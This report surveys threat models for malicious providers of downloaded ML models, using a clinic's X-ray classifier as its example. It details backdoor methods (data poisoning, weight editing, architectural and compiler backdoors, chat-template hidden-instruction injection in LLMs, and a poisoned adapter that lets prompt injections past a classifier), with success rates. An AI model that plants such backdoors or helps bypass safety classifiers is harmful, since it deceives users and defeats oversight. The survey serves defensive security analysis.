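# Threat models for malicious model providers and non-expert users who deploy in isolation

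## What is an outsourced model, and who are the parties?

An outsourced model is a machine-learning model built by someone other than its user. The user may have commissioned it or downloaded it from a model hub, a public site where anyone with an account can publish models. The provider is the party that trains or publishes the model and supplies it to the user. A threat model for this arrangement specifies what a dishonest provider might want, know and be able to do, and what the user does in defence.

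This report considers a malicious provider that nobody can identify and a user with no machine-learning expertise. The model runs in an isolated environment, meaning a system whose connections to other systems are blocked or limited to a specified few. Isolation shuts the provider out after delivery. How well this protects the user depends on what the provider put into the model beforehand, and on who supplies the model's inputs and reads its outputs.

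### The model and what comes with it

Most of the research concerns neural networks. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of malicious providers, describes such a network as a function y = F(x; Θ). For an image classifier, x is the pixels of the image, y is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label, and Θ is a large collection of adjustable numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's output by weights wᵢ, adds offsets bᵢ, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ, giving the output aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

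A person chooses the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, their sizes and φ. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs on a set of labelled examples as close as it can to the correct labels. In ordinary training nobody picks a weight by hand, and a person can learn very little about how the network will behave by reading the finished weights.

Hugging Face, which runs a widely used model hub, makes the same distinction in its *Loading models* documentation, where the architecture is the model's skeleton and a "checkpoint" is one set of weights for it. A newly initialized architecture has random weights and produces nothing useful. The checkpoint contains everything the model has learned, including anything the provider deliberately trained into it.

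The user receives a model package containing the weights, a configuration file with settings such as the number of layers, and a modelling file whose code computes each layer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds items that come with language models in particular: tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads; adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights; prompt templates; loading scripts; and third-party software packages. The survey calls these artefacts large, opaque and hard to inspect. Size alone can be an obstacle, since Hugging Face's software splits any checkpoint above 50 gigabytes into several files, though an image classifier would normally be much smaller.

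Because the package contains both weights and code, it can do harm in two ways. The weights can hold a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs or under conditions the provider has chosen. The files can also carry a code payload, which is ordinary malicious software delivered with the model.

### From training to daily use

People outsource training because it takes a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues estimate that a large network needs weeks of computation on many graphics processors, which few businesses have. So the provider gathers data, trains the network and uploads the package. On Hugging Face's hub, each model is stored in a repository with a model card that describes it.

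The user then downloads the package and loads it. According to Hugging Face, the software first builds the architecture with random weights, then reads the trained weights from file and replaces the random ones with them. The files can come from the hub or a local directory, so a machine with no internet connection can load a model that someone carried over on a disk.

Whose code runs when a model is loaded matters a great deal for security. If the software library already contains the code for an architecture, it uses its own copy. If the publisher has supplied custom code, the user must switch on a setting that permits it, and that code then runs on the user's machine. Hugging Face scans repositories for malware but still tells users to take extra care when they allow custom code. The older "pickle" format for weights is also, in Hugging Face's words, "known to be insecure", and the software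 loads a safer format where the publisher offers one.

Some users fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. A user without expertise will more likely run it as delivered, and daily use does not change its weights.

### Goals, knowledge, capability and access

Threat models in this field take an attacker apart into a few components. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how separate attackers can help one another, use a finer scheme of seven components. Four are enough for most purposes:

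- **Goal:** the outcome the attacker wants.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and the user's defences.
- **Capability:** what the attacker is able to change.
- **Access:** how the attacker can reach the model once it is running.

Before delivery, a malicious provider knows everything about the model and can change any part of it. Afterwards it keeps that knowledge, but it may lose both the ability to change the model and access to it. Duddu and colleagues grade an attacker's interaction with a model from unlimited queries, through a fixed number or a single query, down to none. If the server is properly isolated, the provider drops from the top of that scale to the bottom at delivery, so it must arrange in advance anything it wants to happen later.

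Parties also differ in how much of the model they can see. A party with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers, while one with white-box access can read the model's full description, including its weights. Duddu and colleagues also include a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the architecture and how the model was trained but not the weights. A user who has downloaded a package has white-box access because the weights are on their own disk. However, a user without the skill to analyse the weights is hardly better placed than someone who can only send queries.

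The harms fall into three classes, which follow the usual division of information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*, define these in turn as keeping information from people with no right to it, preventing or detecting unauthorised changes, and keeping systems working when people need them. For an outsourced model they become:

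- **Wrong answers.** The model gives outputs that serve the provider, always or only on chosen inputs.
- **Leaked data.** Information about the user's inputs, or about data used in fine-tuning, reaches someone who should not have it.
- **A compromised or unavailable host.** Code in the package takes over the machine, or the model runs so slowly, or fails so often, that nobody can use it.

The textbook definitions do not fit perfectly. Luqman and colleagues describe integrity as something that cryptographic hashes protect, since changing a file changes its checksum. This works against a stranger who tampers with a file on its way to the user, but not against a malicious provider, because the backdoored file is the one the provider meant to send. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can publish a valid hash along with it.

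Host compromise is also a slightly awkward fit. Vassilev and colleagues define their field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which a virus in a loading script does not do. A user deciding whether to install the package still has to worry about the virus.

### The two parties of BadNets

Gu and colleagues consider only two parties, a user who wants a network for some task and a trainer who supplies it. They consider two ways the user can get the network from the trainer.

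In the commissioned case, the user has a training set and an architecture in mind but lacks the computing power to train the model. The user sends a description of the architecture to the trainer, who returns a set of parameters Θ′. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, the user measures the model's accuracy on a held-out test set of labelled examples and accepts the model only if the accuracy reaches some threshold. The threshold might come from knowledge of the field, a simpler model the user trained in-house, or a contract.

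The attacker wants the parameters to pass the test, since otherwise the user rejects them. The attacker also wants the model to answer differently from an honestly trained model on every input that contains the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor. Formally, a function P equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and for every x with P(x) = 1 the model outputs a label l(x) that differs from the honest label. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label appears, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The attacker may change the training procedure in any way, and may even set the parameters by hand.

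The attacker never sees the user's held-out test set, but this secrecy gives the user little protection. The test set contains ordinary examples of the task, and the attacker has ordinary examples too. The attacker only needs a trigger rare enough not to appear in the user's examples. Gu and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits, using as the trigger one bright pixel in a corner that was dark in all the clean images. On test data that the attacker did not have, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. When the pixel was present, the networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. Gu and colleagues call digit recognition a toy problem, but their result shows that a network can be accurate on clean test data the attacker has never seen and still give the attacker's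 label when the trigger is present.

In the downloaded case, the user takes a finished model from an online repository and retrains part of it for a new task. The user can check accuracy on the public test data that often accompany a model, or on private data if there are any. The attacker now needs the backdoor to work in the adapted model, but may never have seen the new task or its data.

A non-expert who downloads a model and runs it unchanged fits neither the commissioned case nor the BadNets download case exactly, and both differences help the provider. In the commissioned case, the user dictates the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to fit the backdoor into the given structure. A downloaded model comes with its own architecture, and a user who cannot read architectures will not object to an odd one. In the BadNets download case,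 retraining disturbs the provider's weights, whereas a user who only runs the model leaves them unchanged.

### Splitting up "the provider"

A single trainer was a reasonable simplification in 2017. Models now pass through more hands, and two lists of roles from 2026 show how many. Duddu and colleagues name eight:

| Role | What the party does | What it could do if malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Supplies raw data | Add poisoned examples |
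| Data provider | Turns raw data into training and test sets | Add poisoned examples |
| Code provider | Supplies the libraries for training and evaluation | Insert code that alters the model's behaviour |
| Model provider | Shares an architecture or a pre-trained model | Share a backdoored one |
| Model trainer | Trains or fine-tunes the model | Tamper with the training set-up |
| Model owner | Owns the result and passes it on for deployment | Tamper with the model |
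| Service provider | Runs the model and answers queries | Infer facts about the training data, or run a tampered model |
| Client | Sends queries | Infer facts about the training data, or copy the model's function |

Their "model provider" is narrower than the provider in this threat model, who may fill any of the first six roles. A publisher on a hub might have done everything from collecting the data to uploading the files, or might have trained nothing. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds harmful code and publishes the result as an improved version. It also notes that some publishers ship unsafe code out of ignorance. An honest publisher can unknowingly pass on data that somebody else poisoned. Treating all the upstream parties as one malicious provider is the cautious choice, and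 probably the only practical one for a user who cannot tell them apart.

The other list starts from hosted services. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names the provider that runs a language model, the developer who builds an application on it, the end user, outside sources of content, and intermediaries such as resellers. It also includes suppliers of data and model files, who are further upstream. Two of its six classes of attacker are easy to confuse. A malicious *service* provider sees every query and answer and can secretly swap in a different model. A supply-chain attacker controls training data, checkpoints, adapters or loaders, and aims to backdoor the model or compromise the host, but need not see any queries.

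By that division, users who run the model on their own machines still face a supply-chain attacker but no longer face a malicious service provider. This helps because Zhou and colleagues found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a service provider without that provider's cooperation. They also note that private deployment, where the weights run in an environment the customer controls or audits, is common in finance, healthcare and government.

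One person can hold two roles at different times, which the role lists show but the two-party picture hides. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a scenario in which a malicious author publishes a language model with its code, an organisation fine-tunes it on private data and puts it online, and the author returns as an ordinary end user to extract the private data through queries. The author has no access to the organisation's machines in between. A threat model that specifies only that the provider has no access after delivery would miss this attack, so it also has to specify who can send inputs to the model and who can see its outputs.

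### A clinic and its X-ray model

Suppose a small clinic wants help in deciding which chest X-rays a doctor should look at first. It finds a model on a hub that sorts images into "urgent" and "routine", published by an account nobody at the clinic has heard of. A member of staff downloads the package and installs it on a server behind a firewall. The clinic's threat model, in its most favourable form, rests on five assumptions:

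1. **The provider.** One unknown party controls everything in the package: weights, architecture, code and configuration. It is malicious and could prepare the package in any way it liked. The clinic cannot link the account to a person or a company, and takes no updates or support from it after the download.
2. **The checks.** The clinic measures accuracy on a few hundred of its own past X-rays with known diagnoses, and accepts the model if the figure is high enough. The provider never sees these images. Nobody at the clinic reads the code, analyses the weights or retrains the model.
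3. **The network.** The firewall lets images in from the clinic's own imaging system and lets results out to the clinic's own workstations. It blocks all other traffic in both directions.
4. **The images.** Every image comes from the clinic's own X-ray machine and shows one of its own patients. The provider cannot submit an image or influence what is in one.
5. **The answers.** Only clinic staff see the model's outputs. Neither the provider nor anyone working with it ever does.

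We assume a malicious provider as a worst case, not as an estimate of how many anonymous accounts are malicious. The assumption about checks is meant to be realistic for a clinic of this size, though it may be slightly optimistic because it supposes that someone sets aside test images.

Isolation is supposed to secure the remaining three, but the firewall enforces only the rule about the network. The clinic's handling of referrals determines whether all the images are its own. For example, a patient may bring a disc of earlier scans from another hospital, and staff may load them without thinking about it. People other than staff may also see the answers if the clinic includes them in its letters to patients, insurers and other doctors.

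## What can a malicious provider change before delivery?

A malicious provider can plant a backdoor through any part of the process it controls: the training data, the training procedure, the finished weights, the architecture, the compiler that turns the model into machine code, or the extra files in the package. Where the evidence ends up depends on which of these the provider uses. For example, a user who inspected the training data might find mislabelled examples, but would not find a change made to the weights afterwards.

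Researchers mostly judge these attacks by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attacker tries to keep it at the level of a model that hasn't been tampered with.

### Training data

Poisoning the training data is the oldest method. The provider adds mislabeled examples that contain the trigger, and normal training teaches the network to associate the trigger with the wrong label while it learns the task. The provider has to know the task and be able to add to the data, but does not need to understand the network's internals.

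Gu and colleagues used poisoning in their 2017 experiments. In one experiment, the trigger made the network read each handwritten digit as the next one up, so a marked 3 was classified as a 4. This worked on more than 99% of marked images, and the network's error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network. Marked images making up a tenth of the training set were enough to produce this result.

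Their experiment with traffic signs is closer to a real danger. The network detected signs in photographs taken from a car and sorted them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The three backdoored networks, one for each sticker, classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

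Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three networks, against 90.0% for the honest one. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who measured each class separately and knew what accuracy to expect from an honest network might have become suspicious.

The user would have to look through the training data to see the poisoning itself, and a downloaded package may not include that data. Retraining helps somewhat, but the backdoor can survive as a moderate loss of accuracy. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained only its last layers on clean Swedish signs, which is a common way to adapt a model. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network adapted in the same way from an American one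 without a backdoor got 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of signs with the trigger right.

A malicious provider could strengthen the backdoor's effect by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger before delivering the network. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and to 68.3% on clean signs. The 25-point loss in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version, which required editing the finished weights as well as poisoning the training data.

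Later studies disagree about whether larger models take more poisoned data to backdoor. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, found that larger image models needed more poisoned images before the attack worked reliably. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found the opposite in language models: five poisoned examples had no effect on a model with 1.5 billion weights but gave a 58% success rate on one with 7 billion. The settings are very different, because Lelle trained only a small add-on to an already trained model. It would be unwise to assume that a model's size protects it from poisoning.

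### The training procedure

A provider who runs the training can also change how the network learns. In some of their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and the number of examples per update before training on the poisoned data would converge. An attacker who could only add images to the data set could not have made those changes.

Other attacks do not change the training data. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists several. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor by changing the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training, without knowing what the data would be. Another group changed only the order of the training examples. In *ImpNet*'s comparison, this reordering succeeded 45% of the time on average, with results from 16% to 91%, and did not reduce average clean accuracy. The attack is weak by the standards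 of this field, but it adds no false examples, so even a complete audit of the data would find nothing wrong.

The same list includes a backdoor that stays dormant until someone quantises the model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it takes up less memory. The backdoor's average success rate was 99.7%, with practically no effect on clean accuracy. A user who tests the full-size model and then quantises it to fit a small server could miss the backdoor, because it was still dormant during the test.

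To check the training procedure, a user would need the training code and settings, and some assurance that the provider used them. A training script in the package does not give that assurance, because the provider may have run a different one. Backdoors planted through the training procedure are stored in the model's weights, so further training probably affects them much as it affects backdoors planted through poisoned data, but the figures above are not enough to confirm this.

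### Weights edited after training

A malicious provider can add a backdoor to a trained network by directly changing some of its weights, without altering the architecture. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) demonstrated this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, at a time when most early researchers assumed that a backdoor had to come from training. They changed the weights so that neurons that had contributed little to ordinary answers responded to the trigger and pushed the output towards the attacker's chosen label.

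A large enough neural network can approximate any function as closely as one likes, and Hong and colleagues show that single neurons can act as the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". A provider can therefore, in principle, put any rule built from these operations into the weights. Adding the rule to a network that already works is difficult in practice. Careless changes ruin the network's accuracy, very small ones disappear when the user retrains it, and very large ones stand out among the other weights.

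The attacker needs a full view of the network and a few example inputs, but not the training data. Hong and colleagues used between 50 and 250 images of the right general kind. In a direct comparison, poisoning needed at least 1,000 images to match their method's results with 50. Their method took a few minutes for small networks and about an hour for a face-recognition network.

The tests covered four kinds of image (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces) on four architectures. The success rate was at least 96% in every test, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. The face network's accuracy rose from 98% before the edit to 99% after it.

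These backdoors also survived further training fairly well. Hong and colleagues retrained the edited networks for five passes over clean data, which lowered the backdoors' success rate by up to about 11 points and left it at 88% or more. Poisoned networks lost up to 16 points. Clean examples barely activate the edited neurons, so training on them should barely change those neurons' weights. A stronger treatment removes the parts of a network that clean inputs leave inactive. The handcrafted backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time after it, but they did better than poisoned ones only on house numbers and did worse on photographs of objects. Hong and colleagues accept that enough retraining will always remove a backdoor, because it eventually amounts to training a new model.

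Retraining sometimes restored the accuracy that the networks had lost through editing. A provider can therefore do some retraining before delivery, so that the user receives a model that looks better but still contains the backdoor.

Malicious edits to a model's weights are hard to detect by inspection. Hong and colleagues looked for statistical outliers among the weights and found it hard to tell edited networks from unedited ones, and Goldwasser and colleagues have built backdoors that are computationally infeasible to detect. If the provider started from somebody else's public model, the user can at least compare the weights with the original file and see that they differ, but honest fine-tuning also changes the weights.

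### Architecture

A provider who also chooses the architecture can add a separate part to recognise the trigger. *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduced this part to a single extra neuron near the start of the network, which took seven lines of code and made the model at most about 0.1% larger. The trigger is a faint pattern in the pixel values that can differ from image to image. Students asked to compare pairs of images called 4.5% of the images containing the trigger different from the original, compared with 4.3% of exact copies.

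The attacker needs the finished network and the ability to change the code that defines it. Having the original training data made no difference to the results. Liu and colleagues ran 100 million tests on each image network, and the attack succeeded in all of them, while clean accuracy was identical to that of the unmodified model. This is a better result than poisoning or editing usually gives, because the extra neuron stays inactive unless the pattern is present and so doesn't disturb the rest of the network. The attack was less successful on speech recognition, where it changed about 74% of the chosen words in one data set and 75% in another, though they say they did not train it aggressively.

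Retraining the last layers did not affect the backdoor, because the neuron is near the front of the network. If the new task has different labels, the attack still works but produces a different label from the one the provider intended. Retraining the whole network can disable the backdoor, since the first layer changes and the neuron no longer responds to the old pattern. Liu and colleagues point out that retraining everything is expensive and few people do it. It can also reduce accuracy, which fell by 3% to 15% when they retrained large image classifiers on 35,000 images. Another architectural attack on the list by Clifford and colleagues resists retraining, but its attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives.

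Saving a marked image as a JPEG destroys about nine patterns in ten, although an attacker who knows the compression setting can keep trying patterns until one survives.

Users can look for such a backdoor in the code that defines the model. Liu and colleagues showed theirs to seven machine-learning practitioners, who saw nothing obviously wrong, though a reviewer of the paper objected to some unexplained constants. Most practitioners in a survey by the same researchers said they do not read the code of models they download. A simpler protection is to refuse custom code, which should keep users safe from an altered definition of this kind when Hugging Face's software has its own code for the architecture.

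In 2024, Guo and colleagues removed the need for training by inserting a small lookup table into a public image model. When the table detects the trigger, it replaces the model's internal description of the image with that of another image. On two standard image collections, the attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by no more than two percentage points. The attacker needs neither the original data nor the money to train a large model. The same table can improve the model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of image, which gives the provider a feature to advertise and an innocent explanation for the extra component.

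### The compiler

A compiler translates the description of a model into instructions for a particular processor. Ken Thompson warned in 1984 that a malicious compiler can add code to a program that does not appear in its source. Clifford and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks by modifying TVM, a widely used machine learning compiler, so that it added a trigger detector to the models it compiled. When the detector finds the trigger, it overrides the model's output. The attack works even if no one has tampered with the data, training, weights or architecture before compilation.

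The attack succeeded in every test and had no effect on clean accuracy. The override does nothing until the detector fires, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. It shows that the detector works and that clean inputs do not set it off by accident. For comparison, Clifford and colleagues give average success rates of 92.7% for BadNets and 98.8% for handcrafted backdoors, with average clean-accuracy losses of 2.4% and 1.2%. They advise caution with these comparisons because each group used different models and data.

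Ordinary input is unlikely to activate the trigger by accident because the trigger is so specific. For text, it depends on the spacing between repetitions of a word. If there are Q gaps and each can have K lengths, there are K^Q possible patterns. With K = 9 and Q = 7, that makes about 4.8 million patterns, or 22 bits, and a search of all of Wikipedia found no match for the chosen one. The image trigger has 300 bits, so nobody could find it by trying one pattern after another.

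Clifford and colleagues describe three ways for the backdoor to reach a user. The user might download a precompiled model, install a malicious compiler, or install a legitimate compiler to which somebody has contributed a malicious component. The precompiled model is the case that fits a malicious provider. They admit that such a provider could just as easily use another kind of backdoor, but this one is harder to find.

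A user would have to disassemble the machine code to find a backdoor inserted by a dishonest compiler. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model in which the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, within a program of several tens of thousands of lines. They think detection is possible for someone who knows exactly what to look for and intractable otherwise, and they urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models. A user who has the original model can avoid this backdoor by compiling it with an honest compiler. Retraining alone does not help, because the dishonest compiler adds the backdoor again.

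### Chat templates and adapters

Work from 2026 has turned to the smaller files that come with language models, such as chat templates. A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. It runs every time somebody uses the model, before the model processes any text. GGUF, a popular format that packs a whole model into one file, stores the template alongside the weights.

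*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman et al., 2026) demonstrates an attack that alters only the model's chat template. If the user's message contains a certain phrase, the template adds a hidden instruction that the model treats as part of its official setup. If the phrase is absent, the template produces exactly the same text as the original. The attacker needs no training data, does not change the weights, and only has to publish the altered file.

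Eighteen models from seven families answered factual questions with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely", with 500 questions per combination. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% correctly on average. The altered template and the trigger together reduced this to 14.8%, while either alone changed accuracy by only about 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted his son to become, one model answered a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

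Other hidden instructions also worked. Models included a web address chosen by the attacker in about 90% of answers when it was in plain view, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting, and 67% when it was encoded. Success varied much more with models that operate software tools. In one set of tests, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases, but a third did so in only 19%, often because it ran out of room for its reasoning or attended only to the user's task. Because the attack relies on the model following instructions, Fogel and colleagues expect it to work better on models that follow them more faithfully. They found a correlation between the two but did not establish causation.

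A template is readable text, so this backdoor is much easier to inspect than one in the weights. It adds fewer than ten lines, which a line-by-line comparison with the official template reveals. The comparison also flags every honest customisation, and it is impossible when an unknown provider has made its own model, because there is no official template. Hugging Face's automatic scans raised no warning about the altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. Further training changes the weights but not the template, so the backdoor should survive as long as the user keeps the template, although this is inferred from how the backdoor works and has not been measured.

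An adapter is different because it consists of weights. Its author does not control the base model, which the user can get from a known publisher and check against a published hash. Lelle's experiments suggest that the adapter alone is enough to plant a backdoor. He trained adapters that were supposed to recognise prompt injections, which are messages that try to take control of a language model. When a hostile message referred to a particular internet standard, the resulting classifier passed it as harmless.

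Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 honest ones gave the attack a 100% success rate, while clean accuracy stayed at 95.7%, the same as without poison. Ten poisoned examples did almost nothing, but 15 gave an average success rate of 31%, and 24 gave 94%. The attack was less successful under other conditions. With 25 examples, a smaller adapter reached only 53%. A different trigger phrase reached 79%, and one of three adapters for another model family reached 30%. These results come from a single-author preprint that measured success on 60 test messages, so each message accounts for 1.7 percentage points.

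The trigger was also broader than the one in the poisoned examples. Adapters trained with one internet standard as the trigger responded to references to any standard in the same series, and in another model family, nearly any message that began with the word "per" activated the backdoor. A provider that relies on training cannot fully control which trigger the network learns, and a broad trigger is more likely to be activated by accident. Compiler and template backdoors avoid this problem because a program checks for the exact pattern.

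A user would have to analyse the adapter's weights or test many likely triggers to notice the backdoor. None of Lelle's main experiments retrains a poisoned adapter, so it is unclear how long the backdoor would last under retraining.

### Why the provider has all these powers at once

Other attackers can usually tamper at only one stage. A data poisoner contributes examples to a data set that somebody else will use, but does not choose the training settings, may never see the finished network, and cannot fix the attack if it fails. Liu and colleagues add that large companies guard their data well and that an auditor can easily spot a plainly mislabelled image. The maker of a malicious compiler can change a model's weights and program during compilation, but cannot influence the training data or the files that come with the model, and reaches only people who use that compiler.

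Someone who copies an honest model and republishes it can change everything after training. The provider of a finished package can do the same and also ran the training. From the raw data to the download, no honest party is in a position to notice a problem.

A malicious provider can attack at whichever stage the user is least able to check. Hong and colleagues point out that cleaning the training data or limiting its influence may stop a poisoner, but does not stop someone who edits the weights later. The provider can also combine methods, as Gu and colleagues did when they poisoned a network and then amplified the result. Before publishing the model, the provider can test it as often as it likes, including with any publicly available detection tool, and change whatever reveals the tampering.

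The user can block some of these routes. Refusing custom code and precompiled models prevents most changes to the architecture and the compiler from reaching the user. The X-ray model in the clinic example has no chat template and doesn't need an adapter. The remaining routes are the training data, the training procedure and direct editing. All three change the weights, which the clinic cannot refuse without refusing the model itself.

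| Control point | Access the attacker needs | Who might have only this access | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knowledge of the task; ability to add examples | A contributor to a data set | Weakens the backdoor, which survived retraining of the last layers |
| Training procedure | Control of the training code, its settings or the order of the data | A supplier of training code | Probably similar, since the result is in the weights |
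| Edited weights | The finished network and a few example inputs | Someone who republishes a model | Success fell by up to about 11 points after five passes over clean data |
| Architecture | The finished network and the code that defines it | Someone who republishes a model | No effect if only the last layers change; full retraining can disable LoneNeuron |
| Compiler | Control of the compiler or of the compiled file | A supplier of compilers | None if the user compiles again with the same compiler |
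| Chat template | Ability to publish an altered file | Someone who republishes a model | Probably none while the user keeps the template |
| Adapter | Control of the adapter's data and training | The author of the adapter | Unknown |

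## What does anonymity change?

The clinic cannot link the account that published its X-ray model to any person or company. This anonymity greatly reduces what the provider stands to lose if somebody finds a backdoor, but it does not change what the provider can put into the package.

A named company that trains a model under contract has an address, legal duties to its customer, and other customers who might hear about a fraud. The owner of a pseudonymous model hub account that has published useful models for years would lose followers and standing if a fraud were discovered, even if nobody learned the owner's real name. A new account has no record, and its owner can easily replace it.

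### When an attack pays

A provider who cares only about money will attack when

G > p × L,

where G is the gain from the attack, p is the chance that somebody identifies the provider, and L is the loss that follows. It helps to write p as d × a, where d is the chance that somebody discovers the attack and a is the chance that the discovery leads to the provider. The figures below are invented, and only show how the inequality behaves.

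Suppose an attack is worth $200,000 and has a 10% chance of discovery. A named firm's customers know who supplied the model, so a is 100%. If the firm would lose $50 million in contracts, damages and fines, its expected loss is 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, which is 25 times what the attack is worth.

Now suppose the provider uses a disposable account, and a discovery has a 1% chance of leading to the person behind it. That person would lose $2 million, including the monetary equivalent of a prison sentence. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × $2 million = $2,000, a hundredth of the gain. Better detection would not help much, because even certain discovery would raise the expected loss to only $20,000.

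A pseudonymous account with a record falls between an anonymous provider and an identified one. If the account is worth $30,000 to its owner, a 10% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $3,000, on top of the small risk to the owner personally. That might deter a petty fraud but not an attack worth $200,000. A patient attacker could also build a good record to exploit later.

Having its name attached to a model does not always deter a company from attacking. With these figures, the attack is worthwhile for the firm once the chance of discovery falls below 0.4%. A firm might believe its chance was that low if it used one of the backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues that are computationally infeasible to detect. The inequality also treats the firm as one person, but an employee who sabotages a model bears only a small part of the firm's loss. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an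 intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

### The objection from reputation

Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) argue in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* that the malicious trainer is an unrealistic threat, because people rarely outsource training and the companies offering it would do "irreparable harm to their reputations" by planting backdoors.

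One defence is designed for a user who trains a model on data from many contributors, some of them malicious. It trains a separate model for each contributor, using that contributor's labels and everyone else's images without labels, and then combines the models' predictions by vote. On traffic signs with a trigger, this raised accuracy from 0.48% to 97.59%. The contributors can stay anonymous, because the user only needs to know which examples came from the same source. However, the user has to do the training and needs several sources of data, whereas the clinic has one source, which delivers a finished model.

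The argument from reputation seems right for established training companies, and the inequality gives the same answer. The argument is much weaker for downloaded models. Commissioned training may well be rare, but 94.5% of the 400 respondents to a survey by Liu and colleagues had used models from the internet or other third parties. The respondents were machine-learning researchers, practitioners and students, and some security researchers, so the survey does not measure how many clinics do the same.

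Many of these models also come from third parties. Liu and colleagues found that 19 of the 50 most popular computer-vision models on the sharing site modelzoo.co were implemented by people with no connection to the original authors. The creators of CycleGAN, an image-generation model, listed more than ten outside implementations without vouching for any of them. Most of the 19 owners openly called their versions unofficial, so they weren't necessarily deceiving anyone. The count shows that a model can become popular without its inventors putting their reputation behind it.

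Some unofficial publishers have a track record to protect. According to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, Hugging Face had about 219,000 model files in GGUF format in January 2026, owned by just over 2,500 accounts. That is an average of nearly 90 files per account, although a few very active accounts could own most of them.

### Borrowed names

An anonymous provider can also use someone else's reputation by republishing a tampered copy of a known model. Liu and colleagues compare this to repackaging Android apps, and note that the attacker can give the copy a slightly different name or call it a third-party implementation. The attacker avoids the cost of training, and the copy performs well because most of it is unchanged.

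Attackers can also take over a trusted name. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who use leaked access tokens to publish from a respected account, or who register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) adds that a platform's reputation and high download counts can lead users to ignore warnings.

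In all these cases, the attacker damages the reputation of the name's owner rather than their own. A good record therefore deters the account's owner from attacking but makes the account more attractive to a thief.

### Malicious uploads on model hubs

Zhao and colleagues also ran their scanner, MalHug, for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800, and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Many of these gave an outsider control of the machine or stole information. Others were researchers' proofs of concept and did no direct harm.

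An earlier search by the security firm JFrog also picked up researchers' experiments. It found roughly 100 suspicious uploads, but JFrog called only ten of them "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024).

Ten of MalHug's 91 models came from a single account, "star23". They connected to machines in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, possibly because the attacker was using intermediaries to hide. One was called "baller10" and contained code much like that of a model JFrog had found under the account "baller423", which no longer existed. In February 2025, another firm, ReversingLabs, reported two more malicious models, one named "ballr7". The similar names suggest, but don't prove, that the same people may have come back under new accounts.

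All 91 models contained code payloads. MalHug scans for dangerous code and does not test how a model behaves, so it would have passed a model whose only fault was a backdoor in the weights. Its count does not measure how common such backdoors are.

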